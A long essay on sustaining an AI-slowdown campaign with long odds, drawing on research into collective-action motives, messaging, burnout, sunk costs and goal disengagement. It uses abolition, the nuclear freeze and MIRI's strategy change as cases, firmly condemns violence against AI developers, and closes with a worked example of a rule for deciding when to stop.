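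Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and nearly 124,000 people. They found similar results and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. But most of the studies asked people what they intended to do. The online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, reports that group efficacy had a correlation of 0.40 with intentions but only 0.24 with behaviour, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in behaviour. The correlations for identity were 0.43 and 0.30. Only seven of the 216 efficacy results could show cause and effect, so some people may believe in their group because they have taken part, not the other way round.

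Anger at injustice suits a campaign to slow AI less well than a campaign against discrimination, because extinction would not single out one group. An organiser can still truthfully say that a few companies are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that anger and a belief that protest could work predicted protest better when the grievance was a particular event than when it was a lasting disadvantage, while group identity predicted protest about equally well in both cases. This suggests that an accident at an AI company could bring in many angry recruits, and that the organiser will need to give them a group they want to belong to before the anger fades.

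People are more likely to take part in a collective effort when they think the group will succeed (group efficacy), even though someone who cares only about the result could stay at home if the group is likely to win anyway. *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013) explains this by participatory efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution makes the group more likely to succeed. In three correlational studies, this belief predicted participation separately from group efficacy.

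Participatory efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution helps, can survive low odds. A volunteer may expect a bill to fail and still believe that her calls raised its chance from 5 to 5.1 percent. The organiser can support that belief by telling her what her work changed, for example that an aide asked for the page she wrote about inspections. This is harder to do for the ten-thousandth person who signs a petition, so a campaign with long odds should offer jobs in which one more person makes a difference.

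People seem to need some belief that change is possible. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* describes three experiments by Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren. In one, 103 Israelis reported how much hope they had for peace, then read a text that either raised or lowered their belief that their group could bring about change by acting together. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren concluded that believing in the group makes people more willing to act only when their hope is high. A speech about strength in numbers may therefore do little for someone who thinks nothing could ever slow AI. She first needs evidence that AI can be slowed, such as the training pauses of 2026.

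People may stay in a campaign for different reasons than they joined it. *A unique motivational profile for activists* (Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 99 Jewish Israelis who campaigned against the occupation of Palestinian land. They had been activists for 11 years on average, with little success. They rated their group's chances low, at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but that rating did not predict how willing they were to take part in future protests. A measure of how many of their friends were activists and how often those friends invited them along did predict it. The same measure also predicted willingness among two larger samples of American activists, but not among people who only sympathised with the cause.

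The study can't show that friendships caused the persistence, since keen activists also make activist friends. Pliskin and colleagues recruited the Israelis through one another, which probably left out isolated people, and nobody who had already quit took part. But the result is useful because it comes from people who expected to fail. An organiser who can't promise success can at least make sure a particular person asks each volunteer to come next time.

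### Frightening and hopeful messages

The largest experiment on gloomy messages, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. People who read a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change were 12.1 percent more willing to share climate information on social media than people who read a passage of literature, the largest increase from any of the messages.

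The researchers also gave people a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations. They paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight. None of the 11 messages and exercises increased the number of trees, and the gloomy text reduced it. Reading that text also made people who doubted climate change less supportive of climate policy.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming problem may feel that planting a tree is pointless. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to read, so people may instead have had less time or patience left for the task. Some of the reduction remained after the researchers adjusted for reading time. Half of the participants still completed all eight pages of the task, so gloom didn't stop everyone from making an effort.

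Fear works better in some settings. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, mostly from health research, and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour a little (*d* = 0.29). The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and better for one-time actions, like getting a vaccination, than for repeated ones. This roughly matches the climate result. A frightening message might get people to ring a senator today, but it is unlikely to keep them drafting amendments for a year.

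Good news can also reduce effort. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that people who read an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions were less motivated to act than people who read a pessimistic one, apparently because they felt less at risk. An organiser who announces that an AI company has paused should also say what the pause does not cover and when it ends.

Experiments on AI-risk messages have mostly measured opinions. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophes but stayed just as concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more to begin with. This is good news for campaigners who fear that talking about extinction will turn people against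 other AI causes. But the experiments tested the effect of a single reading on the general public, and an organiser wants to know how months of bad news affect people who are already worried. Nobody seems to have run an AI version of the tree-planting test.

Expert judgement can't fill that gap. When academics tried to predict how the climate messages would affect tree planting, their predictions were less accurate than assuming that no message would have any effect. An organiser can instead test two invitations by sending each to a random half of her mailing list and counting how many people turn up, rather than how many click. A small list gives only a rough answer. If she sends each invitation to 200 people, and 30 come after one but 20 after the other, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if both invitations worked equally well.

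### Burnout caused by the movement

Activists exhaust one another, as do opponents, police and bad news. Paul Gorski, who founded an American organisation for fairness in education, has interviewed burned-out activists in several movements. He and Cher Chen interviewed campaigners for social justice in education. According to The Society Pages, these activists worked in a culture of martyrdom, where they felt guilty for looking after themselves or even for talking about burnout. Activists of colour also burned out sooner because they met racism within the movement.

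Elmore describes something similar in AI safety. She writes that when people stop living in a constant state of alarm, their allies try to pull them back in because they mistake urgency for seriousness. An organiser who answers emails at two in the morning encourages this, even if she tells everyone else to rest.

Estimates of how much burnout comes from inside movements differ. In a study of 17 animal rights activists, Gorski and his colleagues sorted the causes into three groups: the activists' own psychology, the culture of their organisations and movement, and infighting and marginalisation. The last two lie inside the movement. In Gorski's study of 30 racial justice activists, only one of the four groups of causes did. The other three were the activists' deep sense of responsibility, racism and sexism in society, and backlash such as arrest or surveillance (Refinery29, 2022). These are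 counts of categories, not of causes or people, so the true share could be much higher or lower than two thirds or a quarter.

Refinery29 also reports that about half the activists in one of Gorski's studies gave up organising for good. That doesn't mean half of all activists do, because he chose people who had burned out. Without interviews with people in the same groups who stayed well, we also can't tell which complaints lead to burnout and which are just common. But the accounts do point to problems an organiser can change, unlike decisions made in Congress or Beijing.

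Fighting between allies can make it harder to keep a campaign going. Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry* describes animal groups with similar goals that refuse to cooperate because one wants radical change and another wants small reforms. AI safety campaigners could easily split in the same way, between those who will accept only a treaty on AI and those who would settle for a law on releasing models. Leaders of the two sides can agree in advance not to attack each other's proposals in public, and to tell each other before announcing anything that might cause trouble.

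Driscoll (2020) distinguishes burnout, which forces people to cut back, from dropping out more generally, and cites research finding that committed activists often leave because they feel isolated or have weak ties to other members. So if someone misses two meetings, a friend in the group should call to ask how they are before anyone asks them to do more work.

### Twenty years against the slave trade

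In May 1787 twelve men formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. Nine of them were Quakers, members of a small religious group that had already petitioned Parliament on the subject. Thomas Clarkson travelled thousands of miles to collect evidence from sailors and ports, and William Wilberforce led the campaign in the House of Commons. This is how the main votes there went:

| Year | Votes for abolition | Votes against | What happened |
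|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | 88 | 163 | The Commons refused to consider a bill |
| 1792 | 230 | 85 | The Commons voted for gradual abolition, and the Lords stalled |
| 1793 | 53 | 61 | The Commons refused to take the matter up again |
| 1795 | 61 | 78 | Defeat |
| 1796 | 70 | 74 | Defeat, with several supporters at the opera |
| 1797 | 74 | 82 | Defeat |
| 1798 | 83 | 87 | Defeat |
| 1799 | 54 | 84 | Defeat |
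| 1804 | 124 | 49 | The Commons agreed to a bill, and the Lords postponed it |
| 1805 | 70 | 77 | Defeat |
| 1807 | 283 | 16 | The bill became law |

The early campaign gave ordinary people plenty to do. In 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and many families stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Then Britain went to war with revolutionary France, and the government began to treat mass campaigning as sedition. The slave uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue also frightened many politicians.

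Not everyone kept going through the defeats. Clarkson withdrew in 1794 with his health broken and returned about ten years later. The London committee hardly met between 1797 and 1804. Wilberforce kept bringing motions for most of the 1790s, supported by friends who lived near one another in Clapham and shared his evangelical faith, but he stopped for a few years after 1799. The campaign survived partly because those who left could come back, and because a few people kept the evidence and contacts together while they were away.

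James Stephen, a lawyer in the Clapham group, got round the opposition in 1806 by helping to design a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Ministers presented it mainly as a way to weaken France and its allies, and Wilberforce kept quiet about its larger purpose. The law probably ended well over half of the British trade, and the remaining traders had much less to defend a year later. The prime minister, William Pitt, had died that January, and the new government was much keener on abolition.

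A campaigner for an AI slowdown might similarly support a law against the theft of AI models, if its security rules would also slow the most dangerous training. She should do so only if she thinks theft is a problem, and if someone asks whether she also wants a slowdown, she should admit that she does.

The ban on the slave trade was only a partial victory, since slavery itself remained legal in most of the British Empire until the 1830s. British ships carried more than half a million people into slavery between the first Commons defeat and the ban, and anyone who tells this story to encourage patience should also mention them.

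### The freeze that never happened

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved the proposed freeze. Perhaps a million people marched in New York in June 1982. In August the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to reject the freeze in favour of a weaker version that President Reagan supported. In November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on them.

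The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. But it was not binding, amendments had weakened it, and within three weeks the House approved money for the new MX missile. The Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze. Donors and reporters lost interest, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group, SANE.

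Local groups, many based in churches, gave people votes they could win in town meetings and city councils while the federal government refused the freeze. This worked less well once the national defeats came, because a town could vote for the freeze only once. Some people kept campaigning for peace anyway. In the 1990s James Downton and Paul Wehr compared Colorado peace activists who had stayed active with those who had left. Those who stayed tended to have close ties to other activists, and had arranged their jobs and family lives to leave time for the work.

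The campaign failed by its own measure, but in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons. Some historians credit pressure from peace movements, some credit Gorbachev, and Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up. The campaign's link to limits on nuclear testing is clearer. Mark Hatfield, who had co-sponsored the freeze in the Senate, was one of three senators behind a 1992 law that suspended American tests. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since.

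An organiser shouldn't tell her volunteers that this proves no campaign is ever wasted, because if she counts any good news in the following ten years as a success, she can't find that a campaign failed. But she can learn from the House vote. Politicians could support the freeze and the missile in the same month because the resolution required nothing of them, and a vague statement about pacing AI could be just as easy to sign.

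### Why a list of victories misleads

Speakers at rallies like to list abolition, votes for women and civil rights, which all won after years of defeats. These examples don't show that persistence leads to victory, because people chose them from the campaigns that won. The Chartists, who wanted votes for working men, collected more than three million signatures in 1842, but the House of Commons refused to hear them, and their movement faded long before most of their demands became law.

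The sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid this problem by sampling 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 without regard to fame. Of these, 26 won at least some of what they wanted for the people they represented, 22 collapsed with neither gains nor acceptance by their opponents, and five were accepted but won nothing new.

Half is still not a sensible estimate of the chance of an AI slowdown, because many of Gamson's groups had modest aims, such as higher wages in one trade, and few needed a rival superpower to agree. Abolitionists could also lose for 16 years and win in the seventeenth, but people who fear extinction from AI don't know whether they have that long. The old campaigns are better evidence of how people cope with losing than of how likely they are to win.

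### Aims that are worth having on their own

An organiser whose final aim has a 5 percent chance of success can also choose nearer aims, some of which her group will probably reach. Suppose she picks five for the year: a second sponsor for the bill, a committee hearing, a finished section on inspections, an endorsement from a trade union, and an active group in a new state. If each has an independent, even chance, the group has a 97 percent chance of achieving at least one. They won't be quite independent, since one hostile committee chair could block two of them, but the group should still have some progress to report.

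The organiser should ask whether each aim would be worth achieving if nothing else followed. The law of 1806 passes this test because it stopped ships. A non-binding resolution mostly doesn't. An active group in a new state passes if its members can work on other bills, but not if the organiser only wants to raise the number of states with a group.

### Different jobs for different people

The abolitionists needed Clarkson to gather facts, Wilberforce to speak and Stephen to find the legal trick. Three people with Wilberforce's skills would have helped little. Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it, reaching people the other three could not.

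Bill Moyer, an American organiser, later described four roles in a movement. The citizen appeals to common values, the rebel protests, the reformer works through courts and legislatures, and the change agent organises other people. He thought each role could be played effectively or ineffectively. An effective rebel, for instance, draws attention to an injustice, while an ineffective one is angry at everybody. Moyer based these ideas on experience rather than a test.

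His roles are still useful for checking whether everyone in a group is doing the same thing. Someone who hates crowds can check the wording of a bill, while people who find that boring look after newcomers. Quiet jobs need credit too. If friendships matter as much as the Israeli survey suggests, cooking for the monthly meeting may do more to keep volunteers than speaking at it.

The organiser should also make it easy to stop for a while. She can offer each role for six months, have two people learn it, and ask whoever held it at the end whether they want to continue, switch roles or take a break. A group that expects everyone to give everything until the end would see Clarkson's ten-year absence as desertion.

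### Telling people the odds

Some volunteers will probably leave if they hear the real odds, as organisers often fear. But volunteers who expect to win within a year may leave after the first defeat. No experiment seems to have compared giving volunteers the real odds with giving them optimistic ones over a long campaign, so the case for honesty rests mainly on keeping people's trust.

An organizer can state the outcome and the date along with her estimate of the odds. She might say she sees about a one in five chance that a federal law that can delay AI training will pass by the end of 2028, and a one or two in a hundred chance of a lasting international agreement. She should then explain what the group adds, since a low figure alone gives nobody a reason to turn up. She should also give funders, reporters and volunteers the same figures, because they will eventually compare what she told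 them.

Some volunteers work better when they aren't thinking about the odds, so the organiser can put the estimate in a document that anyone can read instead of opening each meeting with it. The organiser can then update the estimate every few months.

### After a loss

Defeat can make people more extreme. In 2022 Winnifred Louis and colleagues reported that people became readier to support radical tactics when protest failed. Nicole Tausch and colleagues had earlier found, in one of their studies, that people who had less faith that their group would succeed were less inclined to protest peacefully and more inclined to aggressive action. An organiser whose campaign is unlikely to succeed should therefore make the rule against violence clear before anything goes wrong. PauseAI had to publicly condemn all violence, intimidation and harassment after an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated.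 The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Suppose a Senate committee votes 12 to 9 against a bill that would let a regulator delay AI training. That evening the organiser writes to her volunteers with the result and says that it is a real defeat. She thanks the people whose work affected the vote and explains how it did. Two senators who had refused to meet the group in the spring voted for the bill, and one of them quoted the group's paper on inspections. If the work had achieved nothing like that, she wouldn't claim it had.

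The organiser doesn't announce a new plan on the night of the vote, because she is tired and may choose one only to cheer people up. She cancels the next week's work, invites everyone to dinner, and sets a meeting for two weeks later. There she tells them that since the vote she has lowered her estimate of the law's chance of passing from 20 to 14 percent, and asks what the group should do differently. Three senators said they feared losing to China, so one volunteer offers to draft a version that takes effect only when the main rivals accept similar limits. Another says he is worn out. The organiser asks who can take over his phone list until the summer, and whether he would still like to hear about the dinners.

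## Recognising harmful persistence and deciding when to stop

A group that asks what to do differently after a defeat should also ask whether to continue at all. Committed people find the second question hard. Some need the plan to be good, because their job, friendships or self-respect depend on it. Others can't bear to waste the years they have put in. A very small number become desperate enough to threaten or hurt people.

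### Needing the plan to be good

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a real traffic accident. One person in each pair represented an injured motorcyclist and the other the driver he was suing, and they tried to negotiate a settlement. When people learned their role before reading the file, 28 percent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Those who already knew their side read the evidence as more favourable to it, even though they could earn money by guessing what the real judge had awarded.

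Someone who has campaigned for an AI slowdown for three years tends to interpret evidence in favour of her campaign. In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied (2026) argues that working very hard makes this kind of bias worse, because people pushing hard towards a goal read evidence in its favour and have less time to question it. People in AI safety can't be sure that their work does more good than harm, so they need clear judgement to avoid doing harm. Schmied concludes that, other things being equal, they should push less hard. Schmied thinks the argument applies less to people who work on global health for the sake of those alive today, because they can be more confident that they are helping.

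Schmied lists many ways that AI safety work could do harm. Activism can turn people against the cause, bad regulation can make things worse, and weak safety research can create a false sense of security. People worried about AI safety also played a part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied doubts some of these items but doesn't think anyone can ignore them.

An invented example shows when shorter hours would be worth it. Suppose each hour of a campaigner's work does one unit of good if her plan is sound and one unit of harm if it isn't, and there is a 60 percent chance that it is sound. A 60-hour week is then worth

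60 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 12 units

Cutting her week to 45 hours does more good overall if the extra time to think raises her chance of having a sound plan above about 63 percent, which is a small improvement. But if she starts with a 90 percent chance, her 60 hours are worth 48 units, which 45 hours can't match even with perfect judgement. So the argument for cutting hours is strong for people who are unsure of their effect but weak for those with good reason to be confident, and someone who is deceiving herself will think she has good reason.

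The weakest step in the argument is the claim that effort itself distorts judgement. Schmied calls it well known in psychology but cites no study, and says in a footnote that an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the sentence. The accident experiment shows that taking a side distorts judgement, not that effort does. A campaigner who cuts her week to 20 hours but still sees herself as the person who will get the law passed has nearly as much reason to deceive herself as before.

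One reader suggested that people should push less hard in a direction they have fixed in advance, since checking their own reasoning is also hard work. Schmied answered that consciously trying to be objective may not be enough. Another reader thought a group might reason well even if its members don't, as a court can when the prosecution and the defence each argue for a conclusion they didn't choose. Schmied replied that a business with wrong ideas eventually fails, whereas people trying to improve the distant future get no such feedback. The comparison with a court also assumes that somebody argues the other side, which few campaigns arrange. The same reader pointed out that doing less also has consequences. Schmied agreed that doing nothing isn't the answer, but didn't say how much less anyone should work.

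A campaigner may be deceiving herself if she can't name any result that would make her stop, or if she no longer shows drafts to colleagues who disagree with her. Another sign is that she looks for mistakes only in discouraging news. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had people test themselves for what they believed was an enzyme deficiency. Those who got bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it.

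In a later experiment, Babcock and Loewenstein found that having people list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating cut the share of pairs who failed to agree from 35 to 4 percent. The campaigner can make such a list before she reviews her plan, then ask someone who opposes a slowdown what she has left out. Schmied would also admire people who work extremely hard and openly admit that they can't think clearly about their own project. Their colleagues would then know to ask someone else to judge it.

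### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is time or money that people can't get back, whatever they do next. It shouldn't affect their decision, but it often does. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked 61 people to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips turned out to be on the same weekend. Thirty-three chose the Michigan trip.

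Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. Sixty people buying season tickets at a university theatre either paid the full $15 or received a random discount of $2 or $7. Those who paid in full saw an average of 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with 3.3 in each of the discounted groups. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half of the season, so past spending may influence people less after a few months.

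In their most famous question, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether an aircraft company should spend its last million dollars of research money on a plane that radar can't detect, although a rival was already selling a better one. When the project was described as 90 percent finished, 41 of 48 people chose to spend the money, compared with only 10 of 60 when it had not yet started. But the two versions differed in how close the project was to completion as well as in how much had been spent. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland later varied these separately and found that people responded mainly to how close the project was to completion. That can be a sensible reason to continue. If a campaigner needs only another week to finish a report on inspecting data centres, a fairly small benefit justifies the week.

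People also find it harder to give up on a choice they made themselves. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students played a financial officer dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Students who had made the first choice and then heard that it had gone badly gave that part about $13 million of the next $20 million, while the other groups gave about $9 million. A campaign's founder may therefore be a poor judge of whether it should continue.

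All these experiments involved small sums or imaginary companies. Someone who has given up a career for a campaign may feel a much stronger pull to continue, though nobody has measured it. She may also have built things that are still useful, such as the trust of congressional staff. She should value these by what they can do next year, regardless of the effort they took to build.

It is a bad sign if the campaigner answers questions about the future by talking about the past, or asks for one more month whenever a deadline passes. She can borrow a question from Andrew Grove, then president of Intel. In 1985, when the company was losing money on memory chips, he asked its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said that a new boss would get out of memory chips, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. The campaigner can similarly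 imagine that someone hands her the whole campaign today, with its contacts and half-finished drafts, and also offers her another job. If she would take the other job, she is probably staying because of the years she has already spent.

Bringing in a newcomer may work better than imagining one. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Bad loans may have caused some of the departures, but the new managers also had no need to defend the original decisions to lend.

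### Desperation, threats and violence

Almost nobody who expects AI to kill everyone turns to violence, and there are few known cases connected with AI.

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat. Wired reported that the company had linked the threat to someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said that one of its members had assaulted another and renounced nonviolence. It said it had stopped him from accessing the group's money, told the police that it feared for AI developers' safety, and expelled him.

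On 10 April 2026 someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police accused a man from Texas and in June were still investigating whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). A judge set a date for his preliminary hearing on 8 July (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). No court had yet tested the evidence against him. Details about his mental health also emerged that day, so it would be rash to attribute the attack to despair about AI. The attack led PauseAI to condemn all violence.

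People planning an attack often tell someone. The FBI studied 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 and found that more than half had revealed a violent intention beforehand. Those who noticed worrying behaviour mostly spoke to the person or did nothing, and someone told the police in fewer than half of the cases. Most of the attackers were not political activists, and many people who say something alarming never hurt anyone, but a group can't tell from a conversation who will.

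An organiser should worry when someone who used to argue about laws starts talking about what particular people deserve, says that the time for peaceful methods has passed, or takes an interest in where an executive lives. If anyone makes a threat, she should call the police immediately instead of discussing it with the group. She may have to expel the person, but that cuts them off from the people most likely to notice if they get worse, so she should first tell the police and, if possible, the family. Anyone who notices themselves thinking this way should stop campaigning for now and call emergency services or a crisis line.

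Killing or injuring people who build AI would be wrong even if it slowed AI down, which it probably wouldn't. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Fifty-three percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Groups may turn to violence partly because their cause is already harder, so the gap may not be entirely due to violence. A campaigner who needs senators' votes has even more to lose, since the senators can refuse to meet her.

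### Letting go of a goal

Psychologists use the term "goal disengagement" for withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal that no longer seems attainable. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues use a short questionnaire to measure how easily people do this. It asks how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing something important, and how readily they find new goals.

In 2003 Wrosch and colleagues reported three studies: one of 115 students, one of 120 younger and older adults, and one of 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who found it easier to let go of goals or take up new ones tended to report higher wellbeing. The effect of letting go could also depend on whether people had something else to pursue. In 2007 Gregory Miller and Wrosch followed 90 teenage girls for a year. Those who found it hard to let go of goals showed a larger rise in C-reactive protein, a sign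 of inflammation in the blood.

Letting go of goals and taking up new ones are both only weakly related to quality of life on average. In a 2020 analysis of 31 samples, Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath found a correlation of less than 0.1 for letting go and just under 0.2 for taking up new goals. The difference is some reason for a campaigner to look for her next project before leaving the present one.

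These correlations don't show that learning to let go would make anyone happier. People with money, good health and supportive friends may find it easier both to abandon a goal and to feel well. Low mood may also come before letting go. When Wrosch and Miller followed 97 teenage girls for 19 months, those who started with more depressive symptoms became better at letting go, and this was followed by fewer symptoms.

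The economist Steven Levitt ran a better test. He set up a website where people facing a difficult decision, such as whether to leave a job, could toss a virtual coin, and more than 20,000 people did. Those whose toss came out in favour of a change were more likely to make one, and reported being happier six months later. The study suggests that people who can't decide whether to leave wait too long, although its participants were already close to quitting and not all of them answered the later survey.

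This research is also hard to apply to long odds, because Wrosch's questionnaire is about goals that people have to give up. A slowdown with a 5 percent chance is still possible, and a person can be right to keep working for it even if she would be happier doing something else. The research is more useful to someone who has already concluded that her plan should end and feels that leaving would be a personal failure.

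### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI gave up its main plan but kept working on AI safety. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that a research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI began to cut back its alignment research around then, and in 2023 it began moving into communications and governance.

When MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, it called its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found the public and politicians more receptive than it expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone to estimate the chance that AI would lead to doomsday.

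MIRI stopped relying on the failed programme before it had a replacement, and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for one. Three years passed between the admission of failure and the announcement, which is a long time for people who think little time is left. But if an organisation must find a better plan before dropping a bad one, it can continue with the bad one indefinitely.

A colleague who disagreed with the change wrote in the announcement itself that research was what MIRI did best. One reader predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would discourage others from technical work. MIRI also didn't know whether donors who had funded alignment research would fund the new work. At the end of 2024 it had $16 million, enough for about two years.

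By December 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communications. It had published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Its chief executive had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI still did a little alignment research. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI conceded that it did not yet know how much they would do about it.

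In 2026 MIRI started a daily AI news service, published six more papers on governance, and, in The Hill, called for the United States to lead a global halt, according to its *Announcing* (2026). In October it updated a memo that collects signs of China's willingness to cooperate on governing AI.

Most of these are MIRI's outputs rather than effects on AI development. No government has adopted a halt, and nobody can know what three more years of research would have achieved. MIRI is unusually frank about the earlier work, and says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". When a forum reader asked which projects had failed, one employee, speaking personally, said that an ambitious research push had produced essentially nothing but had still been the right bet. That may well be true, since good bets often lose, but people can say the same of any failed project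 afterwards, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count against a plan.

### How often to reconsider

One commenter on *Fighting without hope* advises people to rank their options, choose the best, and then hardly think about the odds again unless they get important new information, such as proof that the plan can't work.

There is some evidence that planning a task, rather than weighing whether to do it, protects effort. In 2003 David Armor and Shelley Taylor had students either consider whether to take part in a scavenger hunt or plan how they would do it. The planners expected to do better, and they did. Research by Peter Gollwitzer and others suggests that people judge their prospects more even-handedly while they are still deciding than after they have started to plan. A campaigner therefore has reason to keep deciding whether to continue separate from doing the work, because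 doubts slow her down and being absorbed in the work makes her a poor judge of it.

But the commenter's rule can fail if bad news arrives gradually. Suppose a law's chance of passing starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each month. No single month brings important news, but after a year the chance is below 6 percent.

Reviewing too often also takes time away from the work. The example below assumes that a month has 20 working days, that a proper review takes two of them, and that the plan has a 20 percent chance each year of no longer being worthwhile. Any work done after the plan stops being worthwhile is wasted until the next review.

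| Time between reviews | Days spent reviewing each year | Expected days wasted on a bad plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 months | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 6 months | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 year | 2 | 24 | 26 |

Reviewing every three or six months loses far fewer days than reviewing every month or every year. If a bad plan does harm as well as wasting time, the second column should count for more. Doubling it leaves three months as the best interval, at 20 days, and raises the total for yearly reviews to 50. The table leaves out the days a campaigner loses to worry after each review. Counting them would favour six months for some people.

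Questions will come up between reviews. Karnofsky recalls asking colleagues at GiveWell whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on a difficult question or write down their best guess, add the question to a list, and move on. Some questions did deserve the 100 hours. He and his colleagues eventually answered nearly all of the others too, though it took years.

It can also be hard to tell which news is important enough to justify an early review. In November 2026 many people sharply revised their forecasts after METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI #194*, TheZvi thought they had revised too much, though some were making up for earlier revisions that were too small. He advised people to prepare for both a wild 2027 and a fairly normal 2029. A campaigner who changed her plans after every such report would finish very little.

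### A review rule written in advance

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, recommends "kill criteria", which combine a sign that a plan is failing with a date for checking it. An experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw supports the idea. Participants put less money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course.

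Suppose a campaigner is working for a federal law that would let a regulator delay AI training. She thinks it has a 20 percent chance of passing by the end of 2028. Her best alternative is a job testing AI companies' safeguards. In December 2026 she writes this rule:

- I will review the campaign on 30 June 2027, or within a week if the president signs or vetoes an AI bill before then.
- It is a reason to continue if a committee in either chamber approves a bill that includes the power to delay training.
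- It is also a reason to continue if two congressional offices that are new to us ask for our draft.
- It is a reason to switch if the sponsors of the main bills take out the power to delay training.
- It is also a reason to switch if committee staff are using another group's draft and no longer need ours.
- Ruth, a retired congressional aide with no connection to the campaign, will read the evidence and write her recommendation before she hears mine. If there are reasons on both sides, her recommendation decides. If there are none on either side, I will switch.

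She considered counting a committee hearing as a reason to continue, but hearings are cheap. She thinks there is a 95 percent chance of one by June if the law is eventually going to pass, and an 80 percent chance even if it isn't. A hearing would therefore raise her estimate only from 20 to 23 percent. She gives a committee vote for the bill a 60 percent chance by June if the law is going to pass, but only 10 percent if it isn't. After such a vote, the chance of the law would be

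(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.60

or 60 percent. Without a vote it would fall to 10 percent. The vote is a good test because either result would change her estimate a lot.

Two of her conditions concern the law and two concern her own usefulness, since a bill can do well without her help. She made switching the default because people who have put years into a plan tend to stick with it too long. Someone who tends to quit after every bad month should make continuing the default instead. She may change the rule before June if Ruth agrees, but not once she knows the results.

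By 30 June a committee has approved a bill, and the campaigner wants to celebrate. But in May the sponsors won over three members by removing the power to delay training, so the bill now covers only the release of models. Two new offices have asked for the campaigner's draft, which is a reason to continue. Ruth finds from the evidence that both offices want only the section on inspections, which a colleague knows as well as the campaigner does, so Ruth recommends switching. The campaigner spends July handing over the draft and her contacts, tells both offices whom to call, and starts the testing job in August.
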